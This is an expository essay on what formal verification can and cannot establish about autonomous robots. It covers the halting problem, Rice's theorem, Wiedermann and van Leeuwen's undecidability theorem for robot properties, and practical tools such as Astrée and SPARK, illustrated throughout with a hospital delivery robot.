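# Validating semantic properties of autonomous robots: what formal verification can and cannot guarantee

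## Robot programs, proofs and tests

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings, chooses its next action without waiting for a human operator, and carries that action out. Common examples are driverless cars, pilotless aircraft and domestic assistants. People want these machines to run without breaking down, but they also want the car to obey traffic law and the care robot to treat patients decently. Computer scientists call such properties semantic because they concern what a program does when it runs rather than how its code is written. Validating a semantic property means establishing that a robot has it in every situation the robot may meet.

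One way to check a robot's semantic properties is formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove things about programs. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues argue in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2019) that autonomous robots need it because testing and simulation alone cannot ensure that they work correctly. However, Wiedermann and van Leeuwen showed in *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots* (2022) that, under certain assumptions, no procedure can correctly decide, for every robot program, whether the robot has a given non-trivial semantic property. The two positions are compatible because a proof may still succeed for a particular robot.

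### Sensing, planning, acting

A robot's control program is a loop. *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour* (van Leeuwen and Wiedermann, 2021) describes it as some initial set-up followed by three steps that repeat for as long as the robot is on. The program reads the sensors and updates its record of the situation, works out which actions are available and picks one, and then executes that action. The next sensor readings depend partly on that action, since a robot that has rolled a metre down a corridor faces a different stretch of corridor.

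Textbook programs take an input, compute an answer and stop. A robot's loop should never stop, but each pass through it has to be quick, because the robot could otherwise hit a person in its path before it finishes computing how to respond.

The software that runs this loop is usually layered. Perception turns camera images, laser ranges and sound into simple reports such as "person ahead". A decision layer uses these reports to choose an action. Motor control turns that choice into wheel speeds and continually corrects them. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying autonomous systems*, give the example of a pilotless aircraft. Once it has a destination, the autopilot can fly there, and the decision-making component becomes active again only if the destination changes or something goes wrong.

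Fisher, Dennis and Webster also point out that a decision layer rarely works with exact sensor values. Instead it receives alerts, which typically have two values, depending on whether the aircraft has crossed some threshold. A handful of yes/no inputs has a limited number of combinations, which makes proofs easier. For the continuous control underneath, they recommend mathematical analysis and simulation, and for the hardware, testing in real surroundings. Their proofs cover only the decision layer's choices, so if perception misses a person, the robot can still hit someone even when those choices are faultless.

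### A hospital robot

Suppose a hospital buys a robot to carry medicines from the pharmacy to the wards. Its perception layer reports whether a person is ahead, whether someone is calling for help, and whether the door on its route is open. These three yes/no signals give eight possible situations. The robot can idle, move forward, or stand still and alert a nurse. Its decision layer has four rules, and the program applies the first that fits.

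1. If someone is calling for help, alert a nurse.
2. If a person is ahead, idle.
3. If the door is closed, idle.
4. Otherwise, move.

Written out in full, the program is a table with eight rows.

| Person ahead | Call for help | Door open | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | idle |
| no | no | yes | move |
| no | yes | no | alert |
| no | yes | yes | alert |
| yes | no | no | idle |
| yes | no | yes | idle |
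| yes | yes | no | alert |
| yes | yes | yes | alert |

This example is simplified but plausible. The Care-O-bot, a commercially available robotic assistant, works in a suburban house that the University of Hertfordshire has equipped with more than 50 sensors. Its high-level decisions come from a database with 31 default rules, including rules for answering the doorbell and reminding the resident to take medication. Webster, Dixon and colleagues (2016) rewrote these rules in plain if-then form in *Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification*.

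Now let the hospital robot work for six passes of its loop. Write P when a person is ahead, H when someone calls for help, D when the door is open, and a dash for each "no". One possible record is:

(– – D, move), (– – D, move), (P – D, idle), (P H D, alert), (– – –, idle), (– – D, move), …

The robot moves along and stops for a patient. The patient calls for help and the robot alerts a nurse. By the next pass the patient has gone and the door is shut, so the robot waits until it opens. Each pair records the sensor readings and the robot's action. A *run* is an unending sequence of such pairs, and these six are the beginning of one. The robot's *behaviour* is the set of all runs it can produce. Runs will differ from day to day, but the behaviour stays the same unless someone changes the program.

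The set of possible runs is large even for a toy example. If the signals can come in any order, a run can unfold in 8 ways over one pass, 64 over two, and more than a billion over ten. A claim that the robot *always* does something covers every infinite run that begins in any of these ways.

### Verification and tests

A *specification* is an exact statement of what the robot must do. The hospital might require that the robot never moves while a person is ahead, and that whenever someone calls for help, it alerts a nurse in the same pass.

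*Verification* means showing that a program, or a model of it, satisfies its specification. Verifying this program takes about a minute. The program has no memory, so its output depends only on the current situation, and the eight rows cover every pass of every run. None of the four rows with a person ahead contains "move", and all four rows in which someone calls for help contain "alert". This proves both properties for every run, including runs too long for anyone to watch to the end.

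A *test* runs the robot and records what happens. According to *Product Verification*, part of NASA's guidance for engineers, testing yields data at discrete points under controlled conditions. A month of trials in the corridor records a long opening stretch of one run, or shorter opening stretches of several. In *The fridge door is open*, Dixon, Webster and colleagues contrast experiments on the Care-O-bot with model checking, an automatic search through every reachable state of a model. Experiments show what happens in particular runs of the real system, whereas model checking covers all the paths through that model.

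The proof therefore covers more cases than tests do, but it applies only to a description of the robot and its surroundings. In an early model of the Care-O-bot and its house, the doorbell never rang, and the resident's choices were the only source of unpredictability. Dixon and colleagues then built a second model that let the sensors take any value at any moment and included the priorities among the robot's rules, which the first model had left out. They could no longer prove any of the properties that had held in the first. They could not even prove that if the fridge door is open and the robot has not yet told anyone, it will eventually do so, because answering the doorbell has a higher priority and the robot may do that instead.

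Every proof about a robot depends on assumptions about the world around it. Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems*, note that a model of a real environment is necessarily incomplete, and that the verification is correct if the actual environment matches the model. The hospital robot's two guarantees hold for every combination of signals in its table, but they cover only what the sensors report. The robot never moves while the sensor reports a person ahead, but it could still move when a patient is lying on the floor below the sensor's beam.

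### Verified and still wrong

*Validation* means establishing that the robot has the property people wanted, which includes checking whether the specification was the right one. In NASA's terms, verification checks whether engineers built the product right, and validation checks whether they built the right product. Engineers can verify a product against its written requirements in a controlled setting, but NASA's *Product Validation* calls for validating it in the intended environment and, where possible, with its intended users. According to the same guidance, a system can pass verification and then fail validation, with consequences ranging from rework to cancellation of the project.

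The hospital robot can fail in this way if it is halfway through a doorway when a patient's heart stops and four members of staff run a bed down the corridor. Its sensor detects a person ahead, so it idles until the people in front of it leave, but they cannot get past until it moves. The robot still meets its specification. It does not move while a person is ahead, and if somebody shouts for help, it alerts a nurse, although this presumably doesn't help because the nurse is already pushing the bed.

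The three signals are identical for a team with a bed and for a patient out walking, so no rule that uses only the current signals can treat the two cases differently. The robot needs another sensor, and probably a fourth output that lets it back out of the way. The designers left this distinction off their list, so checking the program against the list would not have exposed the problem.

The second requirement has a less obvious flaw. If the loop runs ten times a second and a patient calls for one minute, the specification requires the robot to send six hundred alerts, and nurses will soon mute the robot.

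*Robots in organizations* (Mutlu and Forlizzi, 2008) used ethnographic data from a hospital with an autonomous delivery robot. According to Boinot's summary in *A robot as a co-worker?*, relations with the robot were better in the post-natal unit, where emergencies were rarer, staff had fewer tasks to juggle, and a maintenance worker was always there to load the linen. A proof about the robot's program would have been just as true in the other units. The difference was in the work around the robot, which can be examined only through validation.

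### The halting problem

An eight-row table was enough for the hospital robot because its program has no memory. If it had memory, its response to a person ahead could depend on something that happened three weeks earlier, and the table would no longer be enough to determine that response. It would be useful to have a general method that correctly answers any precise question about what any program will do. The classic result about such methods concerns the simplest question, whether a given program will ever stop.

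To prove anything about *all* programs, one needs an exact idea of what a program is. Alan Turing supplied one in 1936. A Turing machine is an imaginary computer with a tape of unlimited length, divided into squares. A head reads one square at a time, can change the symbol there, and moves left or right according to a finite list of instructions. It is hopelessly slow, but it can compute anything that an ordinary computer can. Course slides from the University of Washington include a machine with four instructions:

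1. Go right.
2. If the square holds 0, go to step 1.
3. If the square holds 1, go to step 1.
4. Stop.

On a tape with a 0 or a 1 in every square, this machine never reaches step 4. Without the third instruction, it would stop at the first 1, but it would still run forever on a tape of only zeros. So whether a program stops can depend on its input as well as its code. The input can also be a program, since a program is a string of symbols. Turing described a universal machine that reads the code of any other machine from its tape and imitates that machine step by step.

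The *halting problem* is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program halts on that input. No procedure can do this correctly in finitely many steps for every program and input. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024) gives a short proof.

If the procedure existed, a programmer could use it as a subroutine in a new program, q, which takes a program p as input. The program q would first use the subroutine to determine whether p halts when given its own text. It would then loop forever if p halts, and halt if p does not. Given its own text, q would therefore halt exactly when it does not halt, which is a contradiction. The rest of q is easy to build, so the subroutine cannot exist.

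Most people credit the theorem to Turing's 1936 paper. *The origins of the halting problem* (Lucas, 2021) partly supports a different history, in which Martin Davis named the problem, and apparently first stated it, in a 1958 book.

The theorem rules out a single procedure that is right about every program, but we can still be right about particular programs. Anyone can see, for example, that the four-line machine never stops on its tape of zeros and ones.

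A question is *decidable* if some procedure always finishes and correctly answers yes or no in every case. Whether a program halts is undecidable, but it is *semi-decidable*, meaning that some procedure confirms every "yes" in finite time but may never return a "no". The procedure is to run the program. If it halts, you will eventually see it halt, but if it doesn't, you will wait forever without learning that it never will. No procedure can confirm every case of *not* halting. If one could, you could run it alongside the program until either the program halted or the procedure confirmed that it never would, and halting would be decidable.

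Much of the difficulty with robots is that it is easier to find a violation than to rule one out. Suppose an examiner has the program of a hospital robot with a large memory and wants to know whether the robot can ever move while its sensor reports a person ahead. The examiner can simulate all 8 possible runs of one pass, then all 64 of two passes, then all 512 of three. If the robot can make such a move, it does so after a finite number of passes, so the search will eventually find it. Otherwise the search continues, and after a year the examiner can report only that no violation has been found so far.

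That does not prove that robots are as intractable as Turing machines. Their loops are designed never to halt, and every pass ends on time, so the theorem about halting does not apply to them as it stands. The property "never moves while a person is ahead" is also far more precise than anything a hospital cares about. Can anyone show that this robot will always treat patients properly? The answer depends on whether "show" means a month on the ward without a complaint, a proof about a model of the ward, or a method that would also have caught a bad robot.

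## What "semantic" means: program text, behaviour and meaning

The hospital robot's program has four rules. A programmer could replace them with the eight-row table and have the robot look up each output, and the new program would produce exactly the same runs. "Has four rules" is a *syntactic* property, meaning that it concerns the program's text or structure, and another program with the same behaviour may lack it. "Never moves while the sensor reports a person ahead" is a *behavioural* property, meaning that if one program has it, so does every program with the same behaviour.

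"Treats patients decently" is harder to classify, because stating it requires concepts such as patient, harm and permission, which appear neither in the program's text nor among its three signals. Such a property is *meaning-level*. The label describes the concepts people need to state the property, so a meaning-level property may or may not also be behavioural.

In everyday speech, "semantic" suggests the meaning-level kind. In the theorems about what procedures can decide, it means behavioural and nothing more.

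### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice published the best known of these theorems in 1953. A property is *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others do not. Rice proved that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial behavioural property. Halting on every input and answering 4 when given 2 are both such properties. The theorem applies regardless of how important the property is or how hard it is to define.

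The definition for robots is equally general. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen treat a property as a set of runs, and a robot satisfies the property if every run it can produce belongs to that set. For "never moves at cycle 7", the set contains every run whose seventh action is not "move". For "acts ethically", it contains every run in which the robot acts ethically, whichever those are. Both properties are equally semantic. They leave aside the semantics of sensor data, which concerns what a signal indicates about the physical world, and warn readers not to confuse it with their subject.

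The property "never moves at cycle 7" is nevertheless decidable for robots. Every pass of the loop ends on time, so an examiner can run the program on all 2,097,152 possible sequences of seven situations and check the seventh action each time. An ordinary program might never produce a seventh output. This does not contradict the robot theorem, which covers only "regular" properties. Roughly, regularity requires that idling at the start never turn a bad run into a good one. This property fails that requirement because one idle pass can delay a move from cycle 7 to cycle 8.

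A property's subject matter does not affect whether it is decidable. "Does nothing unethical in the first seven cycles" would also be decidable if someone could specify which of the two million openings are unethical.

There may be no right way to sort the runs. Suppose the robot brings a patient tablets that she has refused. Her refusal, like the emergency bed in the doorway, makes no difference to the robot's signals, so the run could be identical to one in which she had asked for the tablets. Any set of runs that contains one then contains the other, and even an examiner with unlimited computing power could not separate them. Designers could add a signal for consent, but they would need someone to decide what counts as consent, such as whether a nod is enough, and to build a sensor that detects it. These difficulties are separate from undecidability, and solving one problem would not solve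 the other. Intention is even harder to capture, because two robots with the same behaviour might have different intentions.

### Fox's traits

In 2021 Alfonseca and colleagues used Rice's theorem to argue that no procedure can decide, for every machine, whether it will harm humans. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, replied that the theorem probably does not apply, because the properties people want from intelligent machines are not purely behavioural.

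Fox calls any set of Turing machines a *trait*. The class [M] contains every machine that computes the same function as machine M. A trait T is semantic if [M] ⊆ T for every M in T, which means that the trait never includes one machine and leaves out another that computes the same function. Every other trait is syntactic, including traits that mix how a machine works with what it computes.

A non-trivial trait can be decidable, provided it is syntactic. One example is having exactly n states, where a state is one of the finitely many internal settings that determine a machine's next step. Anyone can decide this trait by counting the states. It is syntactic because adding useless states to a machine changes their number but not the function the machine computes.

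A syntactic property can still be undecidable. Fox's example is the property of having n states *and* halting on every input. Suppose a procedure could decide this for any machine and any n. An examiner could then count a machine's states and run the procedure with that number. The machine would automatically meet the condition on states, so the answer would show whether it halts on every input, which no procedure can decide for every machine.

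This argument rules out only a single procedure that handles every n. A small change extends it to one fixed trait, which is having an even number of states and halting on every input. If the machine has an odd number of states, the examiner adds a useless one, then asks whether the machine has this trait.

Fox's most important argument is that a non-trivial trait with a time limit is always syntactic. All machines with such a trait must answer within some limit, which may depend on the length of the input. For any machine that meets the limit, a programmer can write another that computes the same function but exceeds the limit by first running a pointless loop. Rice's theorem alone therefore does not determine whether the trait is decidable.

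Fox conjectures that morality has such a limit. An autonomous bus carrying twenty schoolchildren might have less than a second to choose between going off a 400-metre bluff, hitting a cyclist, and hitting a car full of elderly people. If it deliberates for too long, it goes off the bluff. A machine that deliberated for too long in almost every moral emergency would not deserve to be called moral, however good its eventual answers.

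Fox makes a similar argument about machines that must keep secrets. A machine could write a secret on its tape, erase it, and then compute the same harmless output as another machine. Anyone watching the tape would learn the secret, so whether the machine keeps secrets depends on more than its output.

As Fox says, Rice's theorem does not cover these traits, but they may still be undecidable, and Fox leaves that question open. The paper gives a test that can prove some syntactic traits undecidable. It applies when a trait includes at least one whole class of machines, plus a finite number of machines from other classes. A procedure that decided such a trait could be combined with a stored list of those extra machines to decide a semantic trait, which Rice's theorem rules out. Fox suggests that this test might settle the case of moral machines, but it cannot if being moral requires acting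 within a time limit, because every class contains machines that are too slow, so the trait includes no whole class.

Checking whether a program always meets a time limit can be as hard as the halting problem. For example, a machine could spend part of its allowed time simulating another program, simulating more steps for longer inputs, and exceed the limit if that program halts during the simulation. The machine meets its limit on every input only if the other program never halts.

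### Is response time part of behaviour?

Running time affects how a robot behaves, although Fox calls it "semantically incidental" because it does not change which output a Turing machine gives for an input. Suppose the hospital robot travels at one metre per second and its program takes a tenth of a second to react to a person ahead. The robot rolls ten centimetres before reacting. With a program that takes two seconds, it rolls two metres and probably hits the person, even though the two programs may compute the same function from sensor readings to actions.

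Whether response time is syntactic depends on what a run records. A run, as defined so far, lists readings and actions in order but gives no clock times. If the robot needs several passes to choose an action, the run shows the delay, because it includes what the robot does in the meantime. A delay within one pass does not show, so two robots whose passes last 10 and 90 milliseconds could have the same set of runs, and therefore the same behaviour. If each pair of reading and action also has a time, their behaviours differ and response time becomes a behavioural property. Adding a pointless loop then changes the behaviour, so Fox's argument no longer works.

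Timed runs seem the better description of a robot, since a few milliseconds can make the difference between hitting somebody and missing them. The choice makes little difference to decidability, though. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen require every pass to finish within a fixed number of instructions and still prove undecidability, because a robot can spread a long computation over many passes. Their theorem does not follow from Rice's, so Fox's objection to using Rice's theorem does not affect it.

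### Crashes are undecidable too

Even a low-level property such as freedom from crashes is undecidable, so decidability does not separate low-level properties from ethical ones. Suppose a robot's laser scanner measures 360 distances and the program stores them in an array, a list with entries numbered 0 to 359. If the program tries to read entry 360 or entry −1, that position is outside the array. In some programming languages this stops the program. In C, the program may continue with whatever value is stored there.

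No procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will ever make such a read, because a programmer can put the read straight after an arbitrary computation. Deciding whether the program reaches the read would then mean deciding whether the computation ends. If the read stops the robot, its absence is a behavioural property. If a C program carries on after the read, the read may have no visible effect on the run. Its absence is then syntactic in Fox's sense, but still undecidable.

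Engineers still routinely prove that programs are free of such errors, using analysers that can return "don't know". One technique is *sound over-approximation*. For each point in the program, the analyser computes a range that includes every value a variable can have there, and possibly some values it never has. If the range for a variable X is 1 to 10 and the next instruction divides by X, the division is safe in every execution. If the range is 0 to 10, the analyser raises an alarm.

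The alarm may be false. A program might record in a variable B whether X is zero, and later divide by X only if B indicates that X is not zero. This is safe, but an analyser that tracks the range of each variable separately doesn't keep track of how B relates to X, so it raises an alarm at the division.

If an analyser that never misses an error raises no alarms, it has proved that the program is free of the errors it checks for. Someone has to examine any alarm it does raise, because the alarm may be false. Since the problem is undecidable, any such analyser that always finishes must raise a false alarm on at least one safe program, but it may raise none on a particular program, such as an aircraft's flight-control software.

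### Astrée and the Airbus

Researchers at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris began building the Astrée analyser in 2001. It looks for run-time errors in C programs, such as division by zero, reads outside an array, and numbers too large for the space reserved for them. In November 2003, Astrée proved fully automatically that the primary flight control software of the Airbus A340 contains no such error, according to the École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*. Analysing the program's 132,000 lines took 80 minutes on a PC. In *The ASTRÉE Analyzer*, Cousot, Cousot and colleagues (2005) reported zero false alarms on programs of up to 400,000 lines.

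Astrée's designers achieved this by specialising. The tool accepts only a restricted kind of C program, without unbounded recursion or requests for extra memory while running. The designers also studied the calculations in flight software, which uses many digital filters. These filters smooth a stream of measurements by combining each new value with earlier ones. If an analyser encloses a filter's possible values in a box, each step rotates the box slightly and a corner sticks out, so the box has to keep growing and the analyser eventually warns of an overflow. An ellipse of the right shape still contains all the values after each step, so it doesn't have to grow. Cousot and colleagues built such ellipses into Astrée.

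Users also have to tune Astrée to reduce false alarms. In *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, Airbus engineers Souyris and Delmas describe applying it to a control program of about 200,000 lines. The first analysis raised 467 alarms, and adjusting some settings reduced them to 327. Many came from one function that divides by the difference between neighbouring entries in a table. In the table they examined, neighbouring entries always differ by more than 1, so the division is safe, but the analysis had not kept the information about which entries were neighbours. The engineers added an instruction to analyse each position in the table separately, and 11 alarms remained.

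At least one of these alarms was genuine, because the program put 3,090,427,953 into a variable whose maximum is 2,147,483,647. Most compilers handle this, but the C standard does not specify the result. Souyris and Delmas eventually eliminated all the false alarms. They add that a proof of freedom from run-time errors is "obviously not a proof that this program is safe".

The method has more trouble with programs whose tasks can interrupt one another, because the analyser must allow for many possible orders of events. According to *INS*, a project summary from the French research funding agency ANR, a successor called AstréeA could analyse 1.6 million lines of such Airbus software after four years of development, but it still raised many alarms.

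### Robot navigation in SPARK

Robot software usually gets less attention than flight software. In *Verification and testing of mobile robot navigation algorithms*, Trojanek and Eder (2014) took three well-known open-source programs that steer robots around obstacles and translated them from C and C++ into SPARK, a restricted version of the Ada language designed for proofs. SPARK's tools generate a list of conditions that must hold for the program to run without errors, and automatic provers try to prove each one.

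Simply running the translated code in a simulator with error checks on exposed bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. One program, VFH+, read array entry −1 every time it started. Another, SND, calculated an undefined number whenever the robot reached its goal. Neither program crashed in the original language, and the undefined number did not affect how the robot moved.

The provers then established 701 of 748 conditions for VFH+, 483 of 540 for ND, and 366 of 375 for SND. The proportion proved is a poor guide to how many bugs a program has. ND had the lowest proportion, yet it was the only program in which the experiments revealed no run-time error. Its code was hard to reason about, with a single loop 200 lines long. *Verifying LLM-Generated Code in the Context of Software Verification with Ada/SPARK (2025)* explains that a condition may go unproved because it is false or because the program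 lacks annotations that the prover needs.

Trojanek and Eder examined SND's nine remaining conditions by hand and concluded that it was free of run-time errors. Two of the nine depended on unstated assumptions about the program's settings. They acknowledge that the conclusion also has a gap, because they assumed, to save time, that calculations with decimal fractions are exact and never overflow.

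### What makes low-level properties easier

Even if crashes and ethics are both undecidable, much of the difference between them is that nobody has to write a new specification for crashes. Cousot and colleagues call the absence of run-time errors an "implicit specification", since the C standard and the machine largely determine what counts as an error. The same definition serves for every C program, so researchers can spend years improving one analyser and use it on many programs. By contrast, a hospital's rules about waking patients apply to that hospital's robot, and somebody has to write them down before the robot can be checked against them.

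In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI coding agents write encryption and communication programs in SPARK and prove them. One module took about six hours of human supervision, compared with about six weeks for a junior developer on a similar implementation. The provers established all 49,280 conditions in the collection, but for most modules they proved only the absence of run-time errors.

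In one of them, an agent swapped two items in the procedure for making encryption keys. Every condition still held, and the opening exchange with another computer appeared to work, but the first encrypted message failed. The proofs were correct, but nobody had specified the order of the items.

Run-time errors are also local. A division by zero happens at one instruction, so an analyser can check each division in the program, though each check may need information from throughout the program. The swapped key items made no instruction fail, and the fault appeared only when two computers had to agree on a key. Unfair treatment of patients can be even less local, if each delivery is acceptable on its own but one ward always waits longest.

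Finally, a proof about array entries needs few assumptions about the world, because the length of the array is in the program. It may still need some. Astrée's users can supply the ranges of sensor values and the longest time the system will run, and a wrong figure could invalidate the proof. An engineer can look up or measure these numbers, but no data sheet lists the values that would identify a patient who would rather be left alone.

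Many robot properties fall between properties of array entries and properties such as decency. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) built a separate safety component for a four-wheeled robot that inspects nuclear sites. The component must stop the robot immediately when it detects an obstacle within five centimetres. They verified the component's decisions and tested the whole robot in simulation and in the laboratory, but left the low-level processing of sensor data outside the proof. The stopping rule is short and precise, but assessing it requires more knowledge of the world than assessing an array does, because whether five centimetres is enough depends on the robot's speed, its brakes and the floor.

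## Why no procedure can decide a behavioural property for every robot

By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide a non-trivial behavioural property for every program. Behaviour here means the *partial function* that a program computes, which gives an output for each input unless the program runs forever on it.

Suppose a procedure could recognise programs that square numbers, and you want to know whether program A halts on the input 5. You could write a new program that takes a number n, runs A on 5, ignores the result, and then returns n². If A halts, the new program squares every number. If A runs forever, the new program never reaches the squaring step and returns nothing. You could therefore find out whether A halts on 5 by applying the procedure to the new program. The same method would work for every program and input, which would solve the halting problem. Since no procedure can do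 that, a procedure that recognises squaring programs cannot exist.

The same argument works for properties other than squaring. If a program that never returns anything lacks the property, the new program ends with the steps of some program that has it. If a program that never returns anything has the property, the new program ends with the steps of a program that lacks it, and a "no" from the procedure then means that A halts.

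### Why robots need their own theorem

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen could not simply apply Rice's theorem to robots, because robots interact with their surroundings, may never stop, and must respond within a bounded time. The new program in Rice's proof first runs A to the end, which could take forever, but a robot has to finish each pass of its loop on time.

A robot can keep to the time limit by simulating A a few steps per pass, but it has to do something in the meantime, such as idle. In Rice's proof the delay does not matter, because the new program computes the same function as one that squares its input immediately. But a robot's behaviour includes the delay, so a robot that idles for a week before it starts delivering medicines may lack properties that one starting immediately has.

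Rice's proof also joins two programs into one, which often makes no sense for robots. For example, a car's driving program would not work on a hospital trolley. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen therefore combine a robot only with another robot that does nothing.

### Robots that idle while they compute

In the model, a robot has a fixed number of input and output ports, and each port carries one of finitely many signals. Each pass executes at most a fixed number of instructions, and the code for a pass contains no loops. If the program gets stuck during a pass, the robot idles and then starts the next pass. Every grammatically correct program therefore counts as a robot program, so an examiner can always tell whether a text is a robot program.

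An *idle robot* outputs "idle" in every pass, whatever its sensors report. Its processor may still be busy, for example simulating a Turing machine. All idle robots have the same behaviour, because a run records readings and actions but not internal computations.

The model allows two ways to combine an idle robot with an ordinary one. In the first, the robot idles until an internal event occurs, such as the end of a simulation, and then behaves as an ordinary robot. In the second, it behaves as an ordinary robot from the start while the simulation runs in the background, and if the event occurs, it idles from then on. Neither needs extra hardware, because an idle robot needs no body of its own.

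A robot satisfies a property only if the property allows all its runs, so a single bad run, however unlikely, means the robot fails. The definition also leaves out some behavioural properties, such as "would have treated this patient the same way on another ward", which nobody can check by looking at each run separately because it compares two runs.

### Regular properties

Because a robot's delay is visible, the proof works only if delay does not change the verdict. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen call a property *regular* if it meets two conditions.

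- (i) If a run violates the property, it still does so after any finite period of idling is added at the front.
- (ii) If a run in which the robot idles for ever violates the property, it still does so after any finite period of activity is added at the front.

Both of the hospital's requirements are regular. The first, that the robot never moves while the sensor reports a person ahead, meets condition (i) because an hour of idling beforehand doesn't undo a violation. It meets condition (ii) automatically because a robot that idles for ever never violates it. The second requires the robot to alert a nurse in every pass in which someone calls for help. An idle robot violates this as soon as anyone calls, even if it responded correctly to every earlier call.

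By their Theorem 1, if a regular property is non-trivial, no procedure can correctly decide for every robot in the family whether the robot satisfies it. A trivial property is easy to decide because the same answer is correct for every robot.

### The reckless robot and the idle robot

Suppose that a procedure can decide, for every robot program, whether the robot ever moves while its sensor reports a person ahead. Let *e* be any Turing machine with its own text on its tape. The usual proof of the halting theorem shows that no procedure can decide, for every such machine, whether it halts. An examiner who wants to know whether e halts can write this robot program:

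1. In each pass, output "idle" and simulate the next ten steps of e.
2. If e has halted, move in every later pass, whatever the sensors report.

If e never halts, the robot stays idle in every run and satisfies the property. Now suppose e halts after a million steps. At ten passes per second, the robot stands still for nearly 28 hours and then drives off. Somebody may be in the way, so at least one possible run violates the property.

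The robot therefore has the property exactly when e never halts. Given the robot's program, the supposed procedure must answer "yes" if e runs forever and "no" if e halts. That would solve the halting problem, so the procedure cannot exist.

This construction follows the rules of the model. Each pass simulates the same small number of steps, so it ends on time. The sensors don't affect e, so the robot turns reckless either in every run or in none. The examiner can write the robot program mechanically by copying the text of e into a template.

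For another property, the examiner replaces the reckless driver with any robot that violates that property. Such a robot has at least one bad run, and condition (i) guarantees that this run is still bad when it follows the initial idling.

The construction fails for the property "alerts a nurse whenever someone calls for help". A robot that idles while it simulates e ignores calls from the start, so it violates the property whether or not e halts. The examiner instead uses a robot that follows its normal four rules while simulating e in the background. If e halts, the robot idles for ever.

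If e never halts, this robot behaves on the ward exactly as the original does, so it answers every call and satisfies the property. If e halts, a patient may call the next day and get no response. By condition (ii), that run violates the property even if the robot answered every earlier call. The robot again satisfies the property exactly when e never halts, so a procedure that decided the property would solve the halting problem.

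For every regular, non-trivial property, one of the two constructions works, because an idle robot either satisfies the property or doesn't. The examiner doesn't need to know which. People may disagree about whether a care robot that does nothing acts ethically, but "acts ethically" is undecidable either way, provided that the property is regular and that some robots satisfy it and others don't.

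The usual proof of Rice's theorem splits into the same two cases, with a program that never halts in place of the idle robot. Brossard (2026) avoids this split in *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem*, and checked the proof with the proof assistant Rocq. The proof uses two programs that search for a whole-number solution to the same polynomial equation. If they find one, the first program then behaves like an example that has the property, and the second like an example that lacks it. If there is no solution, both run forever and behave identically. A procedure that decided the property would therefore give different answers for the two programs exactly when the equation has a solution, so it could be used to decide whether any such equation has one. No procedure can do that for every equation.

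The trick does not carry over directly to robots, because a robot that idles during the search and then behaves well may already have ignored a call for help. It can fail whether or not the search succeeds. The robot theorem therefore needs a second kind of combination, in which good behaviour comes first.

### Compliant robots that no proof can reach

Both constructions produce a robot that complies exactly when e never halts. So no procedure can even list the compliant robots' programs one after another, such that each eventually appears and no other robot's program ever does. With such a list, an examiner could run e while watching the list. Either e would halt or the robot built from e would appear, so the examiner would learn whether e halts.

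This limits proofs as well as automatic procedures. If a computer can check a formal system's proofs, it can also generate them all in order of length and print the name of each robot they show to be compliant. If the system proves only true statements, every robot on the printed list is compliant. But no program can list all the compliant robots and no others, so the list must omit some. It must omit infinitely many, because if only finitely many were missing, a program could complete the list by printing them first. Any such system therefore leaves infinitely many compliant robots without a proof of compliance.

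The robots in Wiedermann and van Leeuwen's proof have a Turing machine attached only to make them hard to analyse. But nothing in the theorem limits the difficulty to such artificial robots. A large control program could contain a computation that is just as hard to predict but serves a practical purpose.

### Properties outside the theorem

A property can be undecidable without being regular. One example is "delivers a parcel at least once", for a version of the hospital robot with a fourth output that releases a parcel. A robot that idles forever violates this property, but one that delivers a parcel and then idles forever satisfies it. Condition (ii) fails because earlier activity can make a violating behaviour compliant. The construction with a background simulation does not work here, because a robot that delivers a parcel in its first hour satisfies the property whatever it does later.

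The argument works if the robot idles while it simulates program e, then releases a parcel if e halts. This robot complies exactly when e halts, so a procedure that decides the property for every robot would solve the halting problem.

The change also reverses which answers an examiner can confirm. To confirm that a robot always delivers, the examiner can simulate longer and longer openings until every opening of some length includes a delivery. If every run includes a delivery, such a length must exist by Kőnig's lemma, a result about infinite trees, because only eight situations are possible in each pass. If some run never includes a delivery, the search never ends. For the regular property "never moves while a person is ahead", the examiner can always confirm a violation but not always compliance.

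Some other properties that are not regular can be decided. Like "never moves at cycle 7", the property "does not move in the first 100 cycles" fails condition (i), because idling at the start can push a forbidden move past the limit. The reckless robot from the proof does not show that this property is undecidable, because e may take longer than 100 cycles to halt, and then the robot complies even though e halts. Simulating every opening decides this property too, but there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ openings of 100 passes, so a practical method would have to avoid simulating them all.

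Traffic law suggests that being legal is not regular, though Wiedermann and van Leeuwen regard it as easy to see that it is. Suppose a driverless car starts up at a stop sign and immediately drives across the junction, breaking the law by failing to stop. If ten seconds of idling at the sign are added to the start of the same run, it includes a proper stop. A traffic code with stop signs therefore violates condition (i).

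The proof works even if a delay would repair some violations. If standing still is legal, it requires only one car with a violation that idling cannot repair, such as a car that ignores every stop sign on its route. If standing still for ever is illegal because the car blocks the road, the examiner can use a law-abiding car that halts in traffic when e does. Regularity conveniently covers many cases at once, but someone applying the result to a real legal code can check the particular violation instead.

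The proof also implicitly assumes that any run possible for the reckless robot at the start is still possible after the delay. This assumption is harmless on a ward, where people walk past at all hours, but it might fail for a robot whose only chance to do damage comes in its first minute.

### Where the unlimited computer comes from

The reckless robot has to simulate an arbitrary Turing machine, which may need any amount of tape. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen therefore assume that each robot in the family either has the full power of a Turing machine or can pass the simulation to an outside computer and wait for its report. In the second case, the robot could be as simple as the hospital robot with its eight-row table, as long as it also had a radio. A server elsewhere would run e and signal the robot if e halts.

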